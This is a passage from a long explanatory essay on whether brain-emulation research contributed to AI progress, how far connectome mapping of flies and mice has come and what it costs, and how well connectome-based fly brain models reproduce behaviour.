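Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the relevance scores into proportions that add up to one. The operation is closer to a database search than to what psychologists had long called "attention". Vaswani and colleagues supported it with translation scores and training times.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as engineers add connections, text and computing power. This result doesn't depend on how brains work, and it let companies estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before they paid for it.

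In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Steven Byrnes (2026) sorts the advances in language models since 2018 into kinds. His view is useful because he studies brain-like AI and would be quick to notice a contribution from the brain, though he says he has no experience training language models. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm raised training efficiency by less than a factor of ten over the whole period, not counting the transformer and a correction to how large a model should be for its training data. The other advances he lists are tricks for handling long texts, better use of hardware, better data, and methods such as training on human feedback and training models to reason at length before answering.

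Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, while nanochat, seven years later, costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. This breakdown is a guess, but a discovery about the brain seems unlikely to explain much of the fall in cost.

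In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) similarly write that neuroscience and AI "have only been loosely inter-connected" and that current AI models are not biologically plausible. They advocate AI that learns from neuroscience, so they had good reason to credit neuroscience with past successes in AI.

### Was there a leak after 2008?

No publicly known step that proved decisive for AI after 2008 depended on connectomics or emulation research, though a few drew on biology. The 2012 ImageNet network used units that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, which made the network train several times faster. Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio had argued for such units the year before, partly because real neurons are silent most of the time. The network also had a layer modelled on how neighbouring neurons inhibit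 one another. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman found that this layer did not improve their results, and it fell out of use.

DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, published in full in 2015, stored its past experiences and learned from them again in random order. Its designers called the method biologically inspired because the hippocampus also replays recent events, though Long-Ji Lin had used it for simulated robots in 1992. Developing the method did not require a wiring diagram of any part of the brain.

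The nearest thing to a direct experiment began in 2016, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started funding a detailed map of a piece of mouse cortex under a programme named Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. The programme aimed to reverse-engineer the brain's algorithms and use them in machine learning, which is almost exactly what the Singularity Institute's group feared. The map now exists, but no leading AI company has publicly credited it with an important method. Meanwhile, deep learning has helped brain mapping by taking over much of the work of tracing neurons through images.

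Research on the fruit fly has contributed slightly more to engineering. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI*, researchers already use the fly connectome in studies of neuromorphic computing, the design of brain-like chips. The initiative describes the combined field of neuroscience and AI as "in its infancy".

Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from the public record. When the independent evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that guards its methods this closely could be using an idea from neuroscience without outsiders knowing. Still, the largest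 steps, such as the transformer and scaling, are public, and their origins are clear.

People, as well as ideas, can carry neuroscience into AI. In January 2011 Hassabis, then at a computational neuroscience unit in London, gave a talk about building AGI at a conference in Oxford hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute. He had co-founded DeepMind the year before. The programme (Future of Humanity Institute, 2011) lists two other speakers that afternoon: Randal Koene, a leading advocate of brain emulation, and Yudkowsky. The group's fear must have seemed concrete to people in that room, because they were listening to a neuroscientist whose stated aim was to build AGI.

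Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar move from neuroscience to AI. Excélsior's profile *Dario Amodei, entre la innovación y la prudencia* describes his doctorate at Princeton, which focused on computational neuroscience. The insight it highlights came later, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, where he noticed that models kept improving as their builders used more computing power. A large emulation programme would have trained more people like Amodei, and some of them would have gone into AI, but it might equally have kept others working on brains. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger. I would not expect either to be decisive, because AI companies can also hire from physics and mathematics.

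### Vindicated, lucky or untested?

On the simplest reading of this record, events vindicated the group. Powerful AI arrived before emulation, as its members expected, and much safety work was still undone. Kaplan writes of "our uncertainties about alignment", meaning that even a leading developer is unsure how to give such systems the right goals. People who had spent the 2010s promoting brain scanners would have had less time for that problem. There is a strong case for this reading if the only question is whether a handful of worried researchers should have made emulation their cause.

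Deep learning's success gives weaker support to the argument the group gave, which was that partial knowledge of the brain would probably produce powerful AI before it produced an emulation. Partial knowledge did help, but nearly all of it was decades old, and the later progress came from calculus, hardware and text. Deep learning also undermined the comparison that had made neuromorphic AI look worse than a designed system, because engineers design the training procedure and then have to study the resulting network almost as a biologist studies an animal. A brain-like AI might still be more dangerous than a language model, but the reason can no longer be that the alternative is a clean mathematical design.

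The group's tiebreaking argument, that promoting emulation would bring superintelligence sooner, also looks doubtful in hindsight. Extra money for brain mapping would hardly have sped up the development of the transformer. So the group seems to have been right for partly wrong reasons. It was right that emulation would not come first and right to be wary of speeding up AI, but it expected the danger to come from neuroscience.

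A serious objection to both readings is that neither the Singularity Institute nor anyone else mounted a large push for emulation, so the absence of a leak may show only that there was little to leak. Past delays have also been long. Convolution took about fifty years to get from the cat's cortex to the ImageNet result. Rescorla and Wagner's rule took twenty years to reach a backgammon program that played close to the level of the best humans, and more than forty to reach DeepMind's Atari player. By those standards, results from a brain map that IARPA began funding in 2016 are not yet overdue.

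Recent progress also gives some reason to think that a single good idea could still matter a lot. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and Kaplan attributes the gains to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a similar index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup came at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has some of its roots in the study of animals, and it became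 central to language models decades after psychologists supplied the idea.

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms are improving. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI (the former Singularity Institute), estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Byrnes's figures are modest by comparison, partly because he counts better data separately, while MIRI's figure includes everything done after pretraining. Even the highest estimate is evidence only that algorithms matter, not that the next important one will come from a brain.

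In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025), Byrnes discussed why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI. In 2026 he still expected another kind of AI to follow language models, one that would not get its abilities from human data and would need very little computing power to reach AGI. If he is right, a discovery about how the cortex learns could be extremely dangerous, because many groups could afford to use it and could test improvements quickly. Of the concerns people still hold, this is the closest to the group's original fear.

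Fellous and colleagues list some abilities that engineers might look to the brain for. Language models learn during a long and expensive training and then stop, while people learn over seconds, days and years. People also store new memories during sleep with little damage to old ones, whereas attempts to make language models learn continually have tended to degrade what they had already learned. These observations come from a workshop in August 2025, and engineers may find ways to add the missing abilities without copying the brain.

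Byrnes's scenario is also becoming a weaker reason to regret or restrict brain research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the work of finding algorithms, according to IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. AI systems could search the neuroscience literature for ideas, which would make published brain maps more useful to AI developers than they have been, or they could find equally good methods without it. In either case, if language models transform research before a brain-like design arrives, what people did about brain mapping in 2011 will have had little effect on the outcome.

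AI did not reach its present state in the way the early AI safety community feared, but what they feared could still happen.

### How much would a push have changed?

Deep learning's lead over brain emulation is, by itself, weak evidence about whether promoting emulation would have been a good idea. Emulation fell behind without being promoted. Promotion could have been worthwhile even if emulation was unlikely to come first, as long as it improved the odds enough, and it would have been worthless if emulation was certain to come first anyway.

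Suppose, using invented dates, that other AI would lead to superintelligence in 2032, neuromorphic AI in 2045 and emulation in 2070. A push brings neuromorphic AI forward by ten years, to 2035, and emulation by thirty, to 2040. Superintelligence still arrives in 2032, from other AI. The push wastes money, but it neither improves safety, as the group hoped, nor makes superintelligence arrive sooner, as it feared.

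If deep learning had instead stalled and other AI would not arrive until 2060, neuromorphic AI would come first either way, but the push would bring it forward from 2045 to 2035. Even with the push, emulation would not arrive until 2040, too late to help. The same push would then lead to the outcome the group wanted to avoid.

In 2011 nobody could be sure how hard AGI would be to build. The ImageNet result was a year away and the transformer six. One participant in the forum thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* described the choice as a gamble on that difficulty. If AGI was very hard, the world would probably get as far as a race to emulation, and if it was easy, earlier work on safe AI would matter more. Deep learning has since settled much of that uncertainty, but anyone deciding in 2011 had to give weight to both possibilities, and a push on emulation mattered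 mainly if AGI was hard. The group's worry about neuroscience was therefore more reasonable as a basis for action than it looks as a prediction.

The argument still needed an estimate of how much a push would help emulation compared with neuromorphic AI. Eth (2017) later made this condition explicit in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, where he argues that speeding up emulation is good if it makes emulation more likely to come first and de novo AI less likely, without making neuromorphic AI more likely. He also suggests that some projects could meet this condition, because neuromorphic AI needs a conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation needs more of the details. A map of neurons and synapses consists almost entirely of such details. IARPA's experience so far fits Eth's distinction, since the agency paid for a map in the hope of getting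 algorithms and, as far as the public record shows, AI developers have got very little from it.

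## How much of a brain can now be mapped?

The map that IARPA paid for covers about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger, and a human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's. The fruit fly has the biggest adult brain that anyone has mapped completely, down to the synapses.

Neuroscientists call a map of the connections between neurons a connectome. When the Oxford roadmap came out in 2008, the only complete connectome was that of a tiny worm. Researchers have since made far larger maps, and in about three years the projected price of a mouse connectome has fallen from billions of dollars to perhaps a hundred million. The lower projections depend on techniques that researchers have so far demonstrated only on tiny samples of tissue.

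### From tissue to wiring diagram

Mapping a brain in this detail destroys it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method much like the one in the Oxford roadmap. Technicians chemically fix the tissue, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces the neurons, and people correct its mistakes.

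If several neighbouring sections of brain tissue are lost during slicing, nobody can be sure how to match the fibres on either side of the gap. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the precautions taken for the mouse map. A machine cut 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick, while staff watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it at once. Five automated microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images. Even so, the team had to change the knife partway through and reconstruct the tissue as two separate blocks.

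An ion beam can do much of the cutting instead. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped a male fruit fly this way in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, repeatedly shaving a very thin layer off the tissue and photographing the fresh surface. The images had a resolution of 8 nanometres in every direction, but seven machines took 13 months to cover less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre.

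To trace the neurons, a neural network predicts which neighbouring points in the images belong to the same cell, and software joins those points into fragments. Other networks detect synapses and identify which cell sends the signal and which receives it. In the mouse map, the software found about 89% of the synapses people had marked by hand, and about 96% of its detections were correct.

The tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins pieces of two different neurons. Axons are the hardest to get right because they are long and thin, and one mistake can cut off everything beyond it. A mouse axon typically needed between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so a single axon can take from a day to two weeks. Fly neurons take only 20 to 30 minutes each, according to Schons's early 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. At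 that rate, proofreading the male fly's neurons would take about 35 person-years, not far from the 44 that Berg and colleagues estimate their team spent.

### Electrons or light

Electron microscopes show the finest fibres and the membranes around them, but only in shades of grey. They show a synapse's location and size, but very little of its chemistry. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the missing information includes which neurotransmitter the synapse uses, what receptors are on the other side, and which ion channels each cell has and where. These molecules help determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how strongly. Software can predict the neurotransmitter from the images, as Berg and colleagues did for the fly, but that leaves out the receptors and channels.

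Expansion microscopy, which researchers first reported in 2015, makes the tissue bigger instead of the microscope more powerful. They soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies and let it swell, so that its parts move away from one another. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres. If the tissue grows by a factor m in each direction, the limit measured in the original tissue is

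r ≈ 200 nm / m

At 16-fold expansion this comes to about 12 nanometres. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, expanded a piece of mouse cortex about 16-fold and could follow even the finest axons. Their method, LICONN, stains all the tissue, so software can trace every cell in it. LICONN can also show where particular molecules are. The sample was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

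A fluorescent stain shows only the molecule it sticks to, so researchers using expansion microscopy have to decide in advance which molecules matter. Nobody yet knows how many an emulation would need, and Schons warns that it could be hundreds. The technique is still improving quickly. *Thousandfold Expansion Microscopy* (Del Valle Batalla, 2026) describes a June preprint reporting expansion beyond a thousandfold, potentially enough to distinguish the building blocks of a single protein.

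Size is a more immediate problem. Twenty-fold expansion in each direction multiplies volume by 8,000, which would turn a half-millilitre mouse brain into about four litres of soft gel. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) notes that hardly anyone has worked on reliable ways to cut such tissue. Cutting the brain before expansion may require an embedding material that stops the tissue from swelling, and the expanded gel may be hard to cut cleanly.

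### The worm and the flies

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, researchers spent more than ten years in the 1970s and 1980s mapping them by hand, at an estimated cost of $16,500 per neuron.

The next complete map of an adult brain came almost four decades later. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped a female fruit fly's 139,255 neurons and the 54.5 million synapses between them. They used 21 million images taken by Davi Bock's laboratory (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026). Fly laboratories around the world corrected the tracings of the neurons they were studying, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge made most of the other corrections, with help from volunteers. The map stops at the neck, so researchers can follow a signal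 from the eye to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, but not on to the neurons that move the legs.

The male fly's map contains 166,691 neurons in the brain and the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, with the connection between brain and cord intact. Berg and colleagues released a preprint in October 2025. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the published version and described the map as the largest brain map to date.

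| Map | Neurons | Synapses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 | About 10,000 | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly larva, 2023 | About 3,000 | About 500,000 | Whole brain |
| Female fruit fly, 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons | Brain without nerve cord |
| Male fruit fly, 2026 | 166,691 | 312 million receiving sites detected | Brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | 84,035 separated from one another in the larger block | 524 million detected | About 1/500 of a brain |

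"Complete" here means that Berg and colleagues are confident they found essentially every neuron they could trace. Only 40.1% of the connections they detected have both ends on neurons that someone has checked. Checked neurons account for 94% of the sending sites but only 42% of the receiving sites. Many of the remaining receiving sites are on thin twigs that the software could not attach to any cell. The female map is similar, with 54.5 million of the brain's about 130 million synapses assigned.

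The map can miss some synapses and still show a strong connection, because two strongly connected neurons usually share many. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that a companion study by Philipp Schlegel and colleagues found that strong connections in the map largely agreed with those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Weak connections are less certain, and anyone who runs the map as a model has to allow for the missing synapses.

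In the same comparison, most of the wiring was similar in the two flies, but the main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varied a lot. A copy that kept one fly's memories would therefore probably need a map of that fly's own brain, although a generic fly brain can take most of its wiring from any fly. The early hopes for safe emulation concerned particular people, so they depended on individual maps, which are more demanding.

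### Recording a mouse and then mapping it

The mouse project, MICrONS, aimed to record neurons firing and then map the wiring among them. In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had used almost exactly this as his example of an impossible request: the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons.

The team used one mouse, genetically engineered so that its excitatory neurons, the ones that stimulate other cells, contained a protein that glows when calcium rises inside an active cell. Over about a week at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, they held the mouse's head still above a treadmill and filmed the neurons through a microscope while the mouse watched videos. They made 14 recordings, each with about 84 minutes of video. Most of the video was ten-second clips from films, sports footage and a virtual world, and the rest was artificial patterns.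 They showed six of the clips ten times in every session to check whether a neuron responded the same way each time. They also tracked the mouse's running, eye movements and pupil size.

Altogether they recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in four neighbouring visual areas. They then sent the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where staff removed, sliced and imaged the same piece of cortex. A group at Princeton aligned the images and traced the cells. The tissue measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living animal, and the reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses.

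Using the two datasets together required finding the recorded neurons in the electron microscope images. Experts lined up the two volumes using 2,934 landmarks that appeared in both, mainly cell bodies and forks in blood vessels. They matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods agreed on matches for 29,620 neurons. Where the experts had also matched a neuron, the automatic match was the same about 89% of the time.

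Proofreading is much less complete. By September 2024 the project had made more than a million edits, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, under 2% of those the team had separated in the larger block. For one fully corrected neuron, the team could trace 1,412 outgoing synapses, 365 of which lead to cells whose responses it had also recorded.

MICrONS fulfilled only part of Crick's wish. It did not record the inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, and it measured electrical spikes only indirectly, through the glow of a calcium sensor. Many axons also extend beyond the block into parts of the brain that nobody mapped.

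Researchers may soon have both neural activity recordings and a wiring map for the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. Schons reports that a team from Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one behaving fish and then scanned its brain. The work had cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team was still proofreading the map in early 2026.

### The distance to a mouse and a person

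Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, put the volume of a mouse brain at roughly 500 cubic millimetres. MICrONS imaged about one cubic millimetre using five microscopes for half a year, or 2.5 microscope-years. At that pace, imaging a mouse brain would take around 1,250 microscope-years and a human brain around three million. The images of the mouse brain alone would take up about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

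The last step, from mouse to human, requires microscopes to cover more than 1,200 times the volume. A person has roughly 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse (about 86 billion versus 70 million), and human neurons are more spread out.

Faster methods would change these figures a great deal. A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, calculates that one microscope running LICONN could image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Combining LICONN's sample preparation with much faster optics would reduce that to about 16,000 microscope-years, or ten years of work for 1,600 microscopes. At today's prices of $175,000 to $250,000 each, the microscopes would cost $280 million to $400 million. No one has yet built a machine that could do this, because the fast systems lack the resolution to trace every neuron.

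In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain, or about 17 times the MICrONS volume, by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Bock, meanwhile, is turning to smaller projects that compare samples for researchers who lack the equipment, so not everyone in the field thinks faster microscopes are best used to map larger brains.

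### Why the projected price fell

*Scaling up connectomics*, published by the British charity Wellcome in 2023, sets a goal of mapping a mouse brain by electron microscopy within 10 to 15 years. It estimates that manual proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. Schons reports that, under the plan, imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years.

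Even this discouraging projection assumed some improvement in proofreading. It implies a proofreading cost of $100 to $300 per neuron, whereas Schons puts the present cost for rodents at about $1,000. Part of the difference may be that more than half of a mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, which should need less correction than those in the cortex.

Schons now projects that a mouse connectome would take about five years and $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron in total. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first one in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, so $100 million is best read as the optimistic end of a range. The estimate relies on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and better tracing software.

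Expansion microscopy reduces the cost of imaging. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* estimates that suitable light microscopes cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000 each. At 24-fold expansion, one microscope would take 155 to 227 years to image a mouse brain, but $100 million would buy enough microscopes to finish in two to four months. These estimates are for hypothetical pairings of microscopes with expansion methods, and they exclude sample preparation, data processing and proofreading.

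E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation in California, developed protein barcodes to reduce proofreading. Researchers inject viruses that carry genes for 18 slightly different proteins, and each neuron takes up a random selection of them. After expanding the tissue, they apply fluorescent antibodies in several rounds to see which proteins each neuron has made. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if a gap separates them.

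Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations, so hundreds of neurons in a whole mouse brain would share each one. If every protein had an even chance of appearing in every neuron, it would take about 50 proteins before one could expect all 70 million neurons to have different combinations. Software can work with fewer proteins because it mostly has to separate neurons whose branches run close together.

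*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. With the barcodes, software could trace a labelled neuron eight times as far before an expected error as with a single fluorescent colour. It also reconnected fibres across gaps of hundreds of microns. Five further stains showed the molecules that mark excitatory and inhibitory synapses.

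How much an eightfold gain helps depends on the length of the axon. If errors fall at random and the average distance between them is L, the chance of tracing a length d without any is

P = e^(−d/L)

The longest excitatory axon in the MICrONS data is 18.9 millimetres. With a hypothetical L of 1 millimetre, software would have practically no chance of tracing it perfectly. With an L of 8 millimetres, the chance rises to about 9%, but most such axons would still need correction. E11's comparison covers only the neurons that the viruses labelled, and its baseline was single-colour light microscopy rather than the best tracing from electron microscope images.

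Google's PATHFINDER improves the tracing itself. It proposes ways to join fragments, then uses a neural network to score how realistic the resulting shape is. The network was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. Schons says PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. With that reduction, Wellcome's figures imply that proofreading would still cost between $90 million and $260 million, which would use up most of Schons's budget or exceed it. Meeting the projection would therefore require barcodes, further advances in software or both.

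Automation is already saving some proofreading work. Software described in *Autoproof* (2025) examined a million loose fragments in the male fly's map and made about 200,000 joins reliable enough to accept without human review. This raised the share of complete connections by 1.3 percentage points. But *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) still calls proofreading the "rate-limiting step", and it releases more than 700,000 expert decisions from fly, fish, mouse and human tissue to train better software.

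Some forecasts are lower than Schons's. Marblestone and Payne expect a mouse connectome to cost closer to $30 million. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate of $7 million per map after $10 million for equipment, provided that barcodes remove proofreading as the main expense. They also think a low-cost human connectome could be less than ten years away. Schons extrapolates that a first human connectome would cost about $100 billion.

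Some of the lowest figures come from people developing the technology. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), E11's Andrew Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years, with the volume of tissue growing about tenfold each year. Going from 0.01 to 500 cubic millimetres takes just under five tenfold increases, so the schedule is possible but leaves almost no room for delay. E11 planned to publish the hippocampus study in early 2025 and did so that September. Payne also noted that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a cheap project would have to compress or discard images as it produced them.

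A connectome for a few hundred million dollars in the 2030s seems plausible, because software is already reducing the largest expense. The claim that someone could do it for $100 million in five years is much more demanding, because it depends on the techniques working together on a volume tens of thousands of times larger than E11's sample.

### Measured against the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan has held up well on imaging. MICrONS imaged sections 40 nanometres thick at a resolution of about 4 nanometres, slightly finer than most of their experts wanted. Work on the fruit fly brain has roughly reached the second level on their scale of success, a complete scan. No mouse brain has been scanned completely, and expansion microscopy, which now makes such a scan look affordable, did not exist when they wrote.

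The second stage of their plan, turning the images into a database of the brain's parts, has gone less smoothly. Software now does most of the tracing, but mapping the fly's brain still took decades of human labour. The usual electron microscope images also lack many of the molecular details needed to estimate how each part behaves.

Recording living neurons would be another way to find that out. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that the amount of data these recordings can capture has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing every spike. They expect maps of larger and larger brains to become feasible, while recordings of every neuron in those brains remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. So far, then, scanning is ahead of cell modelling, which Hanson had most wanted to speed up.

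## Do these maps produce working emulations?

No one has yet built a working emulation of a whole animal from a connectome. Researchers have made running models from maps of the worm and the fly, and the fly models correctly predict how many neurons respond to tastes, touches and moving images. But none of these models reproduces everything its animal does or forms lasting memories as it runs.

The main thing missing is a functional model, the rules that say how each mapped neuron and synapse behaves over time.

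### What the wiring leaves out

Suppose a map shows that neuron A makes 20 synapses onto neuron B. To simulate that connection, a modeller has to know whether A excites or inhibits B, how much each synapse changes B's voltage and how quickly the effect fades. The modeller also has to know how B responds, because some neurons fire a spike when their voltage crosses a threshold, while others, including many of the worm's, pass on smoothly varying signals.

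Neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing chemicals that drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, one family of these chemicals, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A wiring diagram doesn't show where these signals go, or how hunger and experience alter the connections it maps.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how much this matters. They genetically engineered worms so that a pulse of light could activate one neuron at a time while a microscope recorded the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, with the signs of the connections estimated from gene expression.

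Pairs of neurons with stronger predicted responses tended to have stronger real ones, but the simulation predicted response sizes less accurately than if it had assumed the average for every pair. Agreement was still poor after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of every connection to fit their measurements. It improved somewhat in mutant worms that lack one of the main ways of releasing chemicals outside synapses, so some of the mismatch came from signals that the map cannot show. The worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

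### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly results are much more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female fly's connectome into a model of 127,400 neurons. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs, gradually forgets them and fires if the total gets high enough. In symbols, v is a neuron's voltage and g is the input it is currently receiving:

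dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Whenever a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. Software had predicted from the microscope images which neurons were excitatory and which were inhibitory. The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts, a neuron fires at −45, and the time constants T and τ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. With these values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most firing depends on many spikes arriving close together. The researchers chose only the 0.275 themselves and took the other values from earlier work on flies.

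The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron named MN9 lifts the largest segment. The researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes a second, and MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100, which shows that the response depended on the real wiring.

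The model also made a new prediction about a little-understood group of taste neurons, which biologists had thought attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, though not enough to override a strong taste of sugar. Shiu and colleagues saw both effects when they activated the neurons in living flies with light.

Press reports have given the model's accuracy as 95%. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, for example, describes this as its accuracy at predicting "motor behavior". In the paper itself, 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Most of the 164 seem to come from one experiment, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron in turn and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted movement for 11 types, correctly for 10 of them, and no movement for the other 95, correctly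 for 91. That makes 101 correct out of 106, or 95%, which may be where the press figure came from.

Most neurons don't move the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no movement" would have scored 87% in the same experiment. The model also passed a more demanding test by identifying 10 of the 14 neuron types that did produce movement. Excluding this experiment, 84% of its predictions were correct. These results are impressive for such a crude model, but they only cover which neurons matter in a few feeding and grooming circuits. They don't mean that the model behaves like a fly 91% of the time, and Shiu and colleagues warn that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right.

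Two of the model's mistakes probably result from biology it leaves out. One cell type, Phantom, makes real flies extend the proboscis, apparently by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It doesn't have this effect in the model, where every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through neuropeptides. When they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in those cells, the flies fed as poorly as if Usnea had been switched off.

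### Letting the task supply the missing numbers

Another way to get the unknown numbers is to train them. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They fixed the wiring among 45,669 model neurons of 64 types and assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike. This left only 734 unknown numbers, such as how fast each type responds and how strong its synapses are. They then used deep learning to adjust those numbers until the network could estimate the motion in film clips.

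The researchers used no recordings from living neurons in training, so they could use those recordings to test the models. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction of whether a cell responded more to light or to dark was right for all 32 cell types in which biologists had measured this. The models also identified the two families of neurons known to detect the direction of motion.

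Both the detailed wiring and the task were necessary. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted which neurons prefer light or dark, but they poorly predicted which neurons detect direction. Models that had the task but only a coarse description of the wiring also did poorly.

The method depends on knowing what the circuit is for. Decades of research had established that these neurons detect motion, so Lappalainen and colleagues knew what to train the model on. Nobody can write down a comparable task for most of the human cortex. Training different versions of the model also produced different sets of numbers, several of which worked about equally well. This may not matter much for understanding motion detection, but copying an individual would require knowing which set matched that person's brain.

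### The fly on the screen

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, with the activity of its simulated brain shown alongside. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model, is now the company's head of engineering. He and his colleagues connected that model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals from the body to the brain model, calculates the brain's response, and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands out of the brain. It converts this activity into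 simple instructions, which controllers in the body software carry out. Other researchers had already trained the walking controllers to imitate real flies.

| What the viewer sees | Supplied by the connectome model | Supplied by the body software or set by hand |
|---|---|---|
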